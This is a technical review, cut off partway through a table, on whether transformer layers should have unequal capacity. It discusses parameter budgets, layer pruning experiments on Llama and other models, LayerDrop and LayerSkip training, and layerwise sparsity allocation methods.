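# Unequal capacity across transformer layers: the evidence for and against

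## What does it mean to give layers unequal capacity?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the output of the layer below, changes it a little and passes it up, and the model predicts the next token from the top layer's output. In almost every published model, all the layers have the same number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. Some researchers have tried making some layers larger and others smaller while keeping the model's total size the same.

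The uniform stack comes from the original transformer, which had "a stack of N = 6 identical layers" (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's shape mattered little compared with its size. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a much narrower one with 48. Newer comparisons suggest that shape matters more, but their results conflict on whether deeper models do better. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer model beat a wider 9-layer model with equal parameters and computation. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) found that a 64-layer model did worse than a 32-layer model with slightly more parameters.

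None of this settles whether the layers of one model should be alike. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variable-Width Transformers* that studies of model shape have generally kept width constant across layers. Model builders mostly do the same. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists open models from 135 million to 30 billion parameters, each with one set of dimensions for all its layers.

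### The parts of a layer

Inside the model, each token has a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the layer width. This vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot products of a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to are rescaled into positive weights that sum to one. Multiplying the weighted sum of the values by a fourth matrix gives the output. The MLP works on each token separately. It maps the vector up to a larger number of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each unit,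 and maps the result back down to $d$ numbers. The number of hidden units is the MLP width, $d_{\text{ff}}$.

Most current models are "pre-norm", which means that each part rescales its input to a standard size before working on it. The original transformer normalized after each addition instead, and according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) that older arrangement makes training unstable. With $x_{\ell-1}$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and in the form that *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gives, a pre-norm layer computes

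$$a_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(\text{Norm}(x_{\ell-1}))$$

$$x_\ell = a_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(\text{Norm}(a_\ell))$$

where each part has its own normalization and the MLP is

$$\text{MLP}(z) = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,z + b_{\text{up}}) + b_{\text{down}}.$$

Both lines only add to the vector, so its size stays the same from layer to layer. A trained model will therefore still run after a whole layer is deleted (layer pruning). The additive structure also makes MLP width the easiest dimension to vary, because the hidden units exist only inside one layer and no other layer needs to match them. The whole stack shares $d$, so a designer who wants to vary it across layers needs a rule for the coordinates that a narrower layer does not touch.

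### Counting the parameters

GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, has $d = 1024$ and $d_{\text{ff}} = 4096$. In each layer, attention has four 1024 by 1024 matrices, with about 4.2 million parameters in total. The MLP has two 1024 by 4096 matrices, with about 8.4 million, and the vectors $b_{\text{up}}$ and $b_{\text{down}}$ add only 5,120 more. Each layer therefore has about 12.6 million parameters, two-thirds of them in the MLP, and the model's 24 layers have about 302 million.

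In general, attention has $4d^2$ parameters and the MLP has $2 \cdot d \cdot d_{\text{ff}}$. Many newer models use a gated MLP, which has a third matrix and so $3 \cdot d \cdot d_{\text{ff}}$ parameters. Bayat, Behrouz and Courville (2026) note in *Tapered Language Models* that designers then usually set $d_{\text{ff}}$ to $\frac{8}{3}d$ instead of $4d$, which keeps the MLP's total at $8d^2$. The MLP's parameter count grows in direct proportion to its width, so in the example above each extra hidden unit adds 2,048 weights in any layer. If the whole layer is widened and $d_{\text{ff}}$ keeps its ratio to $d$, the count grows with the square of $d$, so a layer twice as wide has four times the parameters.

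### Parameters, computation and nonlinear capacity

A layer's "capacity" can mean its number of parameters or its computation, the number of arithmetic operations it performs per token. In a plain transformer, computation closely follows parameter count, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that running a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token, plus a term for the comparisons between tokens in attention, which grows with the length of the text.

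Some designs separate the number of stored parameters from the computation used per token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the MLP with many smaller MLPs, the "experts", and runs only a few of them for each token. LFM2-8B-A1B, which *SLEM* (2026) uses in its experiments, stores 8.3 billion parameters and uses about 1.5 billion of them per token. Its 24 layers are not quite uniform, because the first two have ordinary MLPs and the other 22 have experts. Capacity varies more in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026), a compressed version of a larger trained model. A search procedure chose a different capacity for each of its expert layers according to the estimated effect on accuracy. Recurrent models instead run the same layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. For this reason, *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends that a controlled comparison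 state stored parameters, training exposure and computation in use separately.

A layer also has nonlinear capacity, the ability to compute something that a single linear map cannot. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) points out that without $\sigma$, the MLP's two matrices multiply into one. In the example, a matrix of about 1 million numbers could then replace the original 8.4 million. A trained MLP can also keep its $\sigma$ and still behave almost linearly on the inputs it receives. One can check this by fitting a linear surrogate, a single affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) that approximates the MLP's output as closely as possible. Two layers with equal parameter counts and equal computation may therefore use very different amounts of nonlinearity, and a finding about one of these quantities does not carry over to the others without further argument.

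### Allocation profiles and matched budgets

An allocation profile describes how capacity is distributed across layers. Researchers have given the same few profiles several sets of names. In *OpenELM*, a family of language models from Apple, Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues (2024) steadily increased the number of attention heads and the MLP width from input to output and called this layer-wise scaling. *Crown, Frame, Reverse* (2025) starts from that scheme and names further variants, some of which also keep the first or last layer at full size. The table lists the terms used in the rest of this report.

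| Profile | Where the capacity is | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equal in all layers | "isotropic" (Mehta and colleagues) |
| Early-heavy | Mostly near the input | "tapered" (Bayat and colleagues); "reverse" (*Crown, Frame, Reverse*) |
| Late-heavy | Mostly near the output | "layer-wise scaling" (Mehta and colleagues) |
| Middle-heavy | Mostly in the middle layers | "crown" (*Crown, Frame, Reverse*) |
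| Narrow-middle | Mostly at both ends | "×-shaped" (Wu and colleagues) |

A larger model usually predicts better than a smaller one, so a fair test of a profile needs a uniform baseline, meaning a model with identical layers trained on the same budget. To match the baseline, the profile's MLP widths must average to the baseline's MLP width. Suppose the 24 layers of the example fall into three groups of eight with MLP widths of 6144, 4096 and 2048. A layer in the first group then has 16.8 million parameters and a layer in the last group has 8.4 million, but the total is still 302 million. The computation also matches, because an MLP's operations, like its parameters, are proportional to its width.

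When layers differ in width, a model cannot match a uniform baseline in both parameters and computation. Parameters grow with the square of the width, $d^2$, whereas the cost of comparing tokens in attention grows with $d$. If one of two layers goes from 1024 to 1280, the other must shrink from 1024 to about 677 to keep their combined parameters constant. The average width then falls to about 979, so the model does somewhat less computation than its baseline. Wu and colleagues show that any unequal set of widths that matches a uniform model in parameters has a lower average width. A researcher has to choose which budget to match and should report the other.

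### Loss and perplexity

The usual yardstick for such comparisons is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

The loss $L$ is measured in nats, and lower is better. Perplexity is $e^L$. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

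Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a fixed difference in loss is a fixed percentage change in perplexity. A fall of 0.01 nats lowers perplexity by about 1 percent, which is 0.2 points for a model at 20 and 0.3 points for a model at 30. Comparing studies in nats or percentages is therefore safer than comparing them in points. Fahim and Karim found a large gap between their 32-layer and 64-layer models, 0.12 nats, or about 13 percent in perplexity.

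The effects of unequal allocation can be small enough to arise by chance. Two training runs of the same design end at different losses if they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, trained a uniform model of 440 million parameters with five random seeds, and the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.022 nats, or about 2 percent of perplexity. They therefore compared each allocation with the uniform model trained from the same seed, which shared its initialization and data order. Without this pairing, a single run that beats its baseline by 1 percent is weak evidence that the allocation helped.

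### Total contribution and marginal value

Suppose the total MLP width is fixed at $B$ and the loss depends on the widths $w_1, \ldots, w_L$ of the individual layers. The marginal value of a layer is the fall in loss from adding a little capacity to it. If one layer has a higher marginal value than another, moving some width from the second to the first lowers the loss, and the designer should keep moving width until the values are equal. At the best allocation, then,

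$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_\ell} = \mu \quad \text{for every layer } \ell,$$

with the same $\mu$ throughout. The exception is a layer already at the smallest width allowed, which may have a lower marginal value because it has nothing left to give up.

Most of the evidence from trained models measures the total contribution of a layer's capacity rather than its marginal value. Removing a layer shows this total, which can be large even when the marginal value is tiny. The table shows how much each successive unit of MLP width reduces the loss, in nats, in an invented model with two layers, A and B, of four units each.

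| Unit of width | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.800 | 0.060 |
| 2nd | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 3rd | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| 4th | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 5th | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 6th | 0.002 | 0.030 |

Removing A's MLP raises the loss by 1.000 nats, the sum of the gains from its first four units, while removing B's raises it by only 0.195. A is about five times as important by this test, but the best allocation gives three units to A and five to B. Moving one unit from A to B raises the loss by 0.010 nats through A's smaller size and lowers it by 0.035 through B's larger size. The net reduction is 0.025 nats, or about 2.5 percent of perplexity. Moving a second unit would raise the loss by 0.040 and lower it by only 0.030. Moving a unit from B to A instead would raise the loss by 0.040 and lower it by only 0.005.

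Two recent papers derive allocation rules from this logic. Mudarisov and colleagues assume that layer $\ell$ adds $\lambda_\ell C_\ell w_\ell^{-a}$ to the loss, where $C_\ell$ measures how hard the layer's function is to approximate, $\lambda_\ell$ measures how much an error there hurts the model's predictions, and $a$ measures how fast the error shrinks with width. In their full version, $a$ also differs between layers. When the marginal values are equal, the best width is proportional to $(\lambda_\ell C_\ell)^{1/(a+1)}$. With $a = 1$, a layer whose product $\lambda_\ell C_\ell$ is four times another's should be twice as wide. Sensitivity alone does not determine the best width, because a layer where errors are very harmful may compute something that a narrow MLP already approximates well.

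*Curvature-Weighted Capacity Allocation* (Amaefuna, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that returns grow with the logarithm of the capacity added. Its solution is a form of water-filling, which gives capacity to the layers with the highest return per unit of budget until the budget runs out. Some layers may get none. The paper scores each layer by the drop in loss that a local quadratic model predicts from a small update to the layer's existing weights. This score is closer to marginal value than a removal test is, but it still measures the benefit of adjusting existing weights rather than adding more. In both papers, the optimum is exact only for the assumed loss curve.

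Real layers are also less independent than A and B. When one layer grows, training changes what the others do, so all the values in the table change. The direct test of whether B should be wider is to train models with B wider and A narrower and compare them with a uniform baseline. This requires a full training run for each profile and seed.

Removal tests can still identify layers that would gain little from extra width. If each added unit reduces the loss by less than the one before, the next unit cannot reduce it by more than the average of the existing units. The increase in loss from removing a layer, divided by the layer's width, is therefore an upper bound on the benefit of adding one more unit. This bound is 0.049 nats per unit for B and 0.25 for A. An MLP whose removal barely raises the loss is a poor candidate for widening, unless it needs some minimum width before it becomes useful.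 When removal raises the loss a lot, the bound is high and may be far above the true benefit, as it is for A.

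## Which layers can a trained model do without?

Layer pruning, the deletion of whole layers after training, makes models cheaper to run and gives a direct measure of how much a model depends on each layer. In 2024, two research groups found that large models could lose a quarter or more of their layers, mostly from the upper half, and still answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. If the upper layers matter so little, perhaps model builders should make them smaller.

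### Scoring and deleting layers

A researcher scores every layer by how much it changes the residual stream on a sample of ordinary text, then deletes the layers with the lowest scores. The layer above the gap receives an input unlike any it received in training. Brief further training can repair some of the damage.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call their score Block Influence. If $x_{\ell-1,t}$ is the vector of token $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$ and $x_{\ell,t}$ is the vector as it leaves, the score is

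$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{x_{\ell-1,t} \cdot x_{\ell,t}}{\lVert x_{\ell-1,t}\rVert \, \lVert x_{\ell,t}\rVert}\right].$$

Men and colleagues scored each layer as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its input and output vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a layer that never changes the vector's direction scores 0. They computed the scores on text from books, ranked the layers once and deleted the lowest-scoring ones.

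Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, score a run of $n$ consecutive layers instead. They measure the angle between the vector before the run and the vector after it:

$$d(x_\ell, x_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_{\ell,T} \cdot x_{\ell+n,T}}{\lVert x_{\ell,T}\rVert \, \lVert x_{\ell+n,T}\rVert}\right).$$

$T$ is the last token of the text, the only one that can attend to all the others. For each $n$, they average this distance over many texts and find the starting point $\ell$ where the average is smallest. They then delete the $n$ layers that follow and pass $x_\ell$ directly to the next remaining layer.

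For a single layer and a single token, angular distance and Block Influence carry the same information. A turn of 18 degrees gives an angular distance of 0.1 and a Block Influence of 0.049. The two scores can disagree about a run of several layers, because ten small turns may add up to a large one or partly cancel, and only the angular distance across the whole run shows which happened.

Neither score measures whether a change is useful. Suppose a token's vector is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.995, so the layer scores only 0.005, even if a later layer depends entirely on that second coordinate. The same addition to a vector of (20, 0) would score about 0.001. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream tends to grow with depth. Men and colleagues show that in a newly initialized model the residual vector's length grows roughly as the square root of the number of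 layers, while each layer's addition stays about the same size, so upper layers would get low scores even before training. A low score identifies a candidate for deletion, but the evidence that the model can do without that layer comes from testing the model after deleting it.

### How many layers can go

Men and colleagues deleted layers from four models and tested the models on 13 benchmarks without retraining them. The table lists the deleted layers, counting from 0, and the share of the original average score that each model kept.

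| Model | Layers deleted | Parameters removed | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 to 29 | 27.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 26 to 35 | 24.6% | 91.6% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 22 to 30 | 24.2% | 85.1% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 26 to 35 | 24.7% | 87.4% |

Although the method scores layers individually, the layers it selected for removal were consecutive in every model and sat just below the top. The paper summarizes the result as keeping about 90 percent of performance after removing about 25 percent of the parameters.

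That summary is somewhat generous, because the original models already scored no better than chance on some of the tests. On CMNLI, which has three possible answers, Llama-2-7B scored 33.0 both before and after pruning. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, its score fell from 71.3 to 53.0. Guessing would score 25, so the model lost about 39 percent of its margin over chance.

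Men and colleagues also compared layer removal with two methods that make the layers narrower. At about the same reduction in size, Llama-2-7B kept only 69 percent of its score with one method and 73 percent with the other. They conclude that the models are more redundant in depth than in width. The comparison left out the further training that one of the two methods normally includes.

Gromov and colleagues removed layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They then repaired each model by fine-tuning it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text with QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Their main test was MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45 to 55 percent of layers from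 the Llama-2 models, 35 percent from Mistral-7B, 25 percent from Phi-2 and 20 percent from the Qwen models. Repair only slightly increased the share of layers they could remove before the drop.

Repair improved the loss on web text far more than it improved MMLU accuracy. Without repair, the loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With repair, the loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed. A repaired model can therefore predict text fairly well and still fail MMLU completely.

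The exact choice of layers to delete mattered little after repair. Gromov and colleagues tried deleting the layers just below the last one, without measuring any distances. Before repair, this did much worse than the angular-distance method, but after repair the two were nearly equal. They take this as strong evidence that the extra training repairs the connection where layers were removed, rather than teaching the model anything new.

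The last layer is an exception. In most of the seven models, runs of layers that included it had the largest angular distances, and Gromov and colleagues advise never deleting it. Men and colleagues traced its importance to the MLP. Deleting the whole last layer of Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, which is a 0.56-nat increase in loss. Deleting only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, whereas deleting only its attention raised it to 7.65, a loss increase of less than 0.01 nats. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works as part of the output stage that turns the vector into a prediction.

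### Knowledge tests and everything else

MMLU is unusually insensitive to damage from pruning. Men and colleagues removed layers step by step from Llama-2-7B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and measured perplexity and MMLU scores. The increases in loss below are calculated from their perplexities.

| Layers removed | Perplexity | Increase in loss (nats) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.03 | 0 | 43.2 |
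| 1 | 8.37 | 0.04 | 42.9 |
| 3 | 9.44 | 0.16 | 42.3 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 0.35 | 43.2 |
| 8 | 22.29 | 1.02 | 41.7 |
| 9 | 40.78 | 1.63 | 43.4 |

Deleting nine layers raised perplexity fivefold but did not lower the MMLU score. The increase in loss per deletion also grew steeply, from 0.04 nats for the first layer to 0.60 for the ninth. Some of that growth comes from the order, since the lowest-scoring layers were deleted first, but Men and colleagues also found that deleting any single deep layer did little harm. The layers seem to compensate for one another, so testing one layer at a time underestimates what a group of them contributes.

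Pruning hurt writing much more than answering multiple-choice questions. On XSum, a test of one-sentence summaries, the pruned Llama-2-7B fell from 19.4 to 0.7 and Baichuan2-7B from 20.8 to almost zero. The 13-billion-parameter models kept more of their scores, with Llama-2-13B falling from 23.5 to 17.6. Men and colleagues then replaced the removed layers of Llama-2-7B with small MLPs and trained the model on 50 billion tokens. Its XSum score recovered only to 4.9, and its average over all the tests rose from 41.2 to 43.2, compared with 47.8 for the original.

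Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate as the model writes, since each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next. Gromov and colleagues tested a similar idea on Llama-2-70B by having it reason in writing before each MMLU answer. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, although the unpruned model scored only about 43 percent in this format, compared with 69 without the written reasoning. Accuracy on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell as soon as they removed any layers. They conclude that the deeper layers may matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

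The GSM8K result supports that conclusion better than the HellaSwag result. HellaSwag is usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to whole continuations, so the drop in score may simply reflect worse text prediction. The contrast between knowledge and mathematics comes from a single model, but it is still a good reason not to apply the MMLU limits to models that work through long problems in writing.

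*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) shows the weakness of multiple-choice tests even more clearly. It stopped ordinary models at a middle layer and sent the vector straight to the output stage. With the upper 20 of its 40 layers unused, Llama-2-13B still scored 49.2 on MMLU, compared with 55.2 for the full model, but its perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 4 to 507. The smaller Llama-2-7B, stopped at layer 20 of 32, answered one prompt by repeating the word "bridge". MMLU only requires a model to rank four options, which it can sometimes do even when it can no longer write a sentence.

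### Removing attention and MLPs separately

Deleting a whole layer does not show which of its two parts the model needed. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, therefore scored attention and MLPs separately. As in Block Influence, each part's score was one minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after it. They then deleted the lowest-scoring parts in one step, without repair. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests after eight deletions of each kind.

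| Model | Original | Without 8 attention parts | Without 8 MLPs | Without 8 whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 67.7 |

An MLP usually has about twice as many parameters as attention, so comparing equal numbers of deletions makes removing attention look less harmful than it is. It is fairer to remove two attention parts for every MLP. In Llama-2-13B, the average score was 66.1 after removing 16 attention parts and 61.9 after removing eight MLPs, a smaller gap than with equal numbers of deletions but still a clear one.

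Mistral-7B did worse without eight MLPs than without eight whole layers, even though deleting whole layers removes more. The two procedures rank different things and can pick different layers, so the MLP procedure probably removed MLPs that matter a great deal despite changing the vector only slightly.

Large models could do without half their attention sublayers on a set of eight tests. Llama-2-70B averaged 71.5 and ran 48 percent faster after He and colleagues removed 40 of its 80 attention sublayers. Its HellaSwag score hardly changed when they removed 32 attention sublayers, but fell from 87.1 to 81.3 when they removed eight whole layers. This suggests that much of the damage from removing whole layers comes from losing their MLPs, at least on that test. But all eight tests use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so they do not measure whether the pruned models can still write well.

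He and colleagues got much worse results from removing whole layers than the other two groups did. After they removed 16 of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers, its MMLU score fell from 68.5 to 29.3. Gromov and colleagues removed about twice as many layers from the same model before its accuracy collapsed, and repair helped only modestly. Men and colleagues removed 20 percent of the model, and its average score on five other tests fell by about five points. All three groups rank layers by similarity, so the difference may come from which layers they deleted. He and colleagues report that their method removes deep layers first and then shallow ones, while the angular-distance method always removes one block of consecutive layers. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but the disagreement means that a reported number of removable layers reflects the removal procedure as well as the model.

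Other researchers have also found that models can do without many of their attention sublayers with little loss in performance. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports that removing a third of them from Llama-2-13B lowered its average performance by 1.8 percent, and that removing MLPs did much more harm. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) uses a score based on entropy, instead of cosine similarity, to choose what to remove. It reports that Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 95 percent of its performance without 12 of its 32 attention sublayers.

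Removing attention layers hurts smaller models more. *DeltaLLM* (2025) applied the method of He and colleagues to Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.2, and found that removal hurt Phi-3.5 more than the 70-billion-parameter models in the original study. He and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's average score fell from 67.6 to 55.4 when half its attention layers were removed, while Llama-3-70B's fell only from 75.1 to 73.3. The 2026 journal version of their paper, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, adds that attention is redundant even in randomly initialized models, so training alone does not explain low attention scores.

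Newer models may also depend more on their upper layers. When Elhoushi and colleagues stopped Llama-3-8B at its middle layer, its MMLU score fell from 66.5 to 27.6, close to guessing, whereas Llama-2-13B had lost only six points. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's longer training. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three different amounts of text, more text lowered the full model's perplexity but sharply raised the perplexity at its middle layer. Stopping a model early is a harsher test than ordinary pruning because it also removes the last layer. Still, the results suggest that the 2024 limits, which come mostly from Llama-2 and its contemporaries, may be too generous for models with more training.

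### Models trained to lose layers

Some training methods make layers removable on purpose. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, introduced LayerDrop, which skips each layer at random with the same probability $p$ during training. A model with $N$ layers then uses $N(1-p)$ of them on average. To prepare it for pruning to $r$ layers, the matching rate is

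$$p^* = 1 - \frac{r}{N}.$$

The formula gives a rate of 0.5 for cutting 16 layers to 8. In practice, the models tolerated more pruning than it implies, so Fan and colleagues used 0.2 in nearly all their experiments and recommended 0.5 only for very small final models.

After training a model with LayerDrop, Fan and colleagues deleted every other layer. More elaborate ways of choosing which layers to delete gave only small gains, and deleting consecutive layers did much more harm. For ordinary models, Gromov and colleagues expected deleting consecutive layers to do less harm than scattered deletions, because every separate gap gives another layer an unfamiliar input. LayerDrop exposes all the layers to such gaps during training, which may explain why scattered deletions work so well with it.

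LayerDrop also slightly improved the full model. On Wikipedia text, a 16-layer model's perplexity fell from 18.7 to 18.3, a drop in loss of about 0.02 nats. Fan and colleagues also compared two 6-layer versions of RoBERTa, a language-understanding model. The version pruned from 12 layers scored 82.9 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the version trained with 6 layers from the start scored 82.3. On another test, QNLI, the pruned version scored slightly lower, at 89.4 against 89.7. A model trained with LayerDrop can thus lose half its layers and still roughly match one trained at the smaller size.

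LayerSkip, the method of Elhoushi and colleagues, drops later layers more often. In a model with $L$ layers, counting from 0, the drop rate of layer $\ell$ is

$$p_\ell = p_{\max}\left(2^{\ell/(L-1)} - 1\right).$$

During training, the first layer is never skipped and the last is skipped at the maximum rate, which is 0.1 or 0.2. In a 32-layer model with a maximum of 0.1, layer 16 has a rate of about 0.04. When a model is trained from scratch, all the rates rise gradually from zero. The method also adds the prediction errors of earlier layers to the training loss, using the same output stage for all of them. The model can then stop early to draft the next few tokens quickly, and the remaining layers check the draft.

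Continued training with LayerSkip lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia at the middle layer from 1,900 to 8.1, while the full model's perplexity stayed at 4.3. But the full model's MMLU score fell from 46.0 to 43.1, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 66.5 to 60.5.

These models provide little evidence about how redundant layers are under ordinary training, because they were trained to work without some of their layers. LayerSkip also builds in the assumption that later layers should matter least. Its results still show that the architecture alone does not determine how removable a layer is. Llama-2-7B had the same 32 equal layers before and after LayerSkip training, and almost the same final perplexity, but it came to depend far less on the upper half.

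LayerDrop offers one cleaner piece of evidence about layer position. Fan and colleagues repeatedly cut a 16-layer model to 8 randomly chosen layers and averaged the results for each missing layer. Losing the first or last layers did the most harm. Training had dropped all the layers at the same rate, so unequal drop rates cannot explain the difference.

### Does removable mean too large?

For designers, the pruning results favour making early layers larger than later ones, except for the last layer, which should stay at full size. But pruning changes a model after its layers have developed different roles, while a designer sets their sizes before training. Fan and colleagues found that, in language modelling, translation and summarization, ordinary models pruned to a given depth did worse than models trained at that depth from the start. The damage from pruning therefore overstates how much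 a designer would lose by leaving the layers out.

If removing a layer does little damage, that does not prove the layer is wasted, because removal measures its total contribution rather than its marginal value. Deleting one layer from Llama-2-7B raised the loss by 0.04 nats, but no pruning experiment measures how much the loss would fall if the other layers had that layer's parameters instead.

Gromov and colleagues offer two explanations for their results, and they lead to different designs. One is that current training fails to make good use of the deeper layers. Better training might then make those layers valuable, and shrinking them would make the failure permanent. The other is that the shallow layers store most of the knowledge. Moving capacity to them could then make sense, but only if the deeper layers' other work, such as mathematics, needs less capacity.

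The answer also depends on the task. Llama-2-70B seems to need just over half its layers when tested on MMLU, but all of them when tested on GSM8K. The task can also change whether attention or MLPs are easier to remove. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) studied models that turn a document into a single vector for search. Models that use the last token's vector could no longer tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones after losing some of their attention parts, but they largely kept this ability after losing some MLPs. Such a model has to gather a whole document into one token, which only attention can do. Later layers were still the easiest to remove, so the pattern over depth held up better under this change of task than the preference for removing attention did.

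For general language models, the attention parts of the upper layers are the best candidates for shrinking. He et al. suggest that future models could have fewer attention parts than MLPs. In the GPT-2 Medium example, leaving attention out of 12 of the 24 layers would free about 50 million parameters, enough to widen every MLP from 4,096 to 5,120 hidden units. The case for narrowing the upper MLPs is weaker, since removing MLPs did much more harm than removing attention in the same experiments.

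## Does pruning some layers more than others beat pruning all alike?

Sparsity pruning can test unequal allocation more directly than deleting whole layers can. It sets individual weights to zero, so researchers can fix the total number of weights removed and change only how many come from each layer.

Suppose layer $\ell$ has $n_\ell$ weights and pruning removes a share $s_\ell$ of them, the layer's sparsity. For an overall target $S$, the problem is

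$$\min_{s_1,\ldots,s_L} \; \text{Loss}(s_1, \ldots, s_L) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\ell n_\ell s_\ell = S \sum_\ell n_\ell.$$

If the layers are equal in size, their sparsities must average to the overall target $S$, and the uniform baseline gives every layer $S$. Trying every combination of sparsities on a large model is infeasible, so researchers compute a score for each layer and convert it into a sparsity.

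A separate rule picks which weights to remove within each layer. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the average size of the activation it acts on and removes the weights with the lowest products. SparseGPT uses curvature information to choose the weights, then adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. All three normally remove the same fraction of weights from every layer, so a researcher can test a new allocation by changing only the fraction for each layer.

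### Four ways to score a layer

Yin and colleagues introduced OWL (Outlier Weighed Layerwise sparsity) in 2023. It counts each layer's outliers, activations far larger than the rest. Setting outliers to zero badly damages a language model, so OWL removes fewer weights from layers with more outliers.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaPruning*, look only at the weights. For each weight matrix $W$ they compute the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ and fit a power law to the larger ones, with density proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A low $\alpha$ means a heavy tail, in which a few eigenvalues are much larger than the others. Random matrices lack such a tail, so Lu and colleagues treat it as a sign that the layer has learned a lot. They average $\alpha$ over the layer's matrices to get a score $q_\ell$, and set

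$$s_\ell = c\left[s_{\text{low}} + \frac{q_\ell - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}\,(s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}})\right],$$

where $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ control how unequal the layers become and $c$ scales the result to meet the target.

PALS (Percentile-Aware Layerwise Sparsity) returns to activations. Jamshidi and Shvets (2026), in *PALS*, take the 99th percentile of the activation sizes in each layer and standardize it across layers to get $z_\ell$. They then shift the sparsity by at most five percentage points:

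$$s_\ell = \text{clip}(S - 0.05\,z_\ell,\; S - 0.05,\; S + 0.05).$$

The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but that would prune the high-scoring layers more, contrary to its own description.

Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LayerIF*, use influence functions, which estimate how the loss on validation examples would change if one training example counted slightly more. For training example $z_i$, validation examples $v_j$ and the weights of layer $\ell$ alone, the influence is

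$$I_\ell(z_i) = \sum_j \nabla_\ell \text{Loss}(v_j)^\top H_\ell^{-1}\, \nabla_\ell \text{Loss}(z_i),$$

where $\nabla_\ell$ is the gradient and $H_\ell$ the matrix of second derivatives. Askari and colleagues add up the positive values, regard a layer with a low total as well trained, and convert the smoothed totals to sparsities with the AlphaPruning formula. The direction is not entirely clear, since the paper's introduction describes pruning the layers with lower influence more. Unlike the other scores, this one depends on the task, so the same model can get several allocations.

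### Gains over uniform pruning

The gains are largest when pruning is severe. The table shows the perplexity Lu and colleagues measured on Wikipedia text at 70 percent sparsity with Wanda. The last column shows how much the loss falls when AlphaPruning replaces uniform sparsity.

| Model | Unpruned | Uniform | OWL | AlphaPruning | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 85.77 | 24.57 | 23.86 | 1.28 |
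| Llama-65B | 3.56 | 15.17 | 8.61 | 7.86 | 0.66 |
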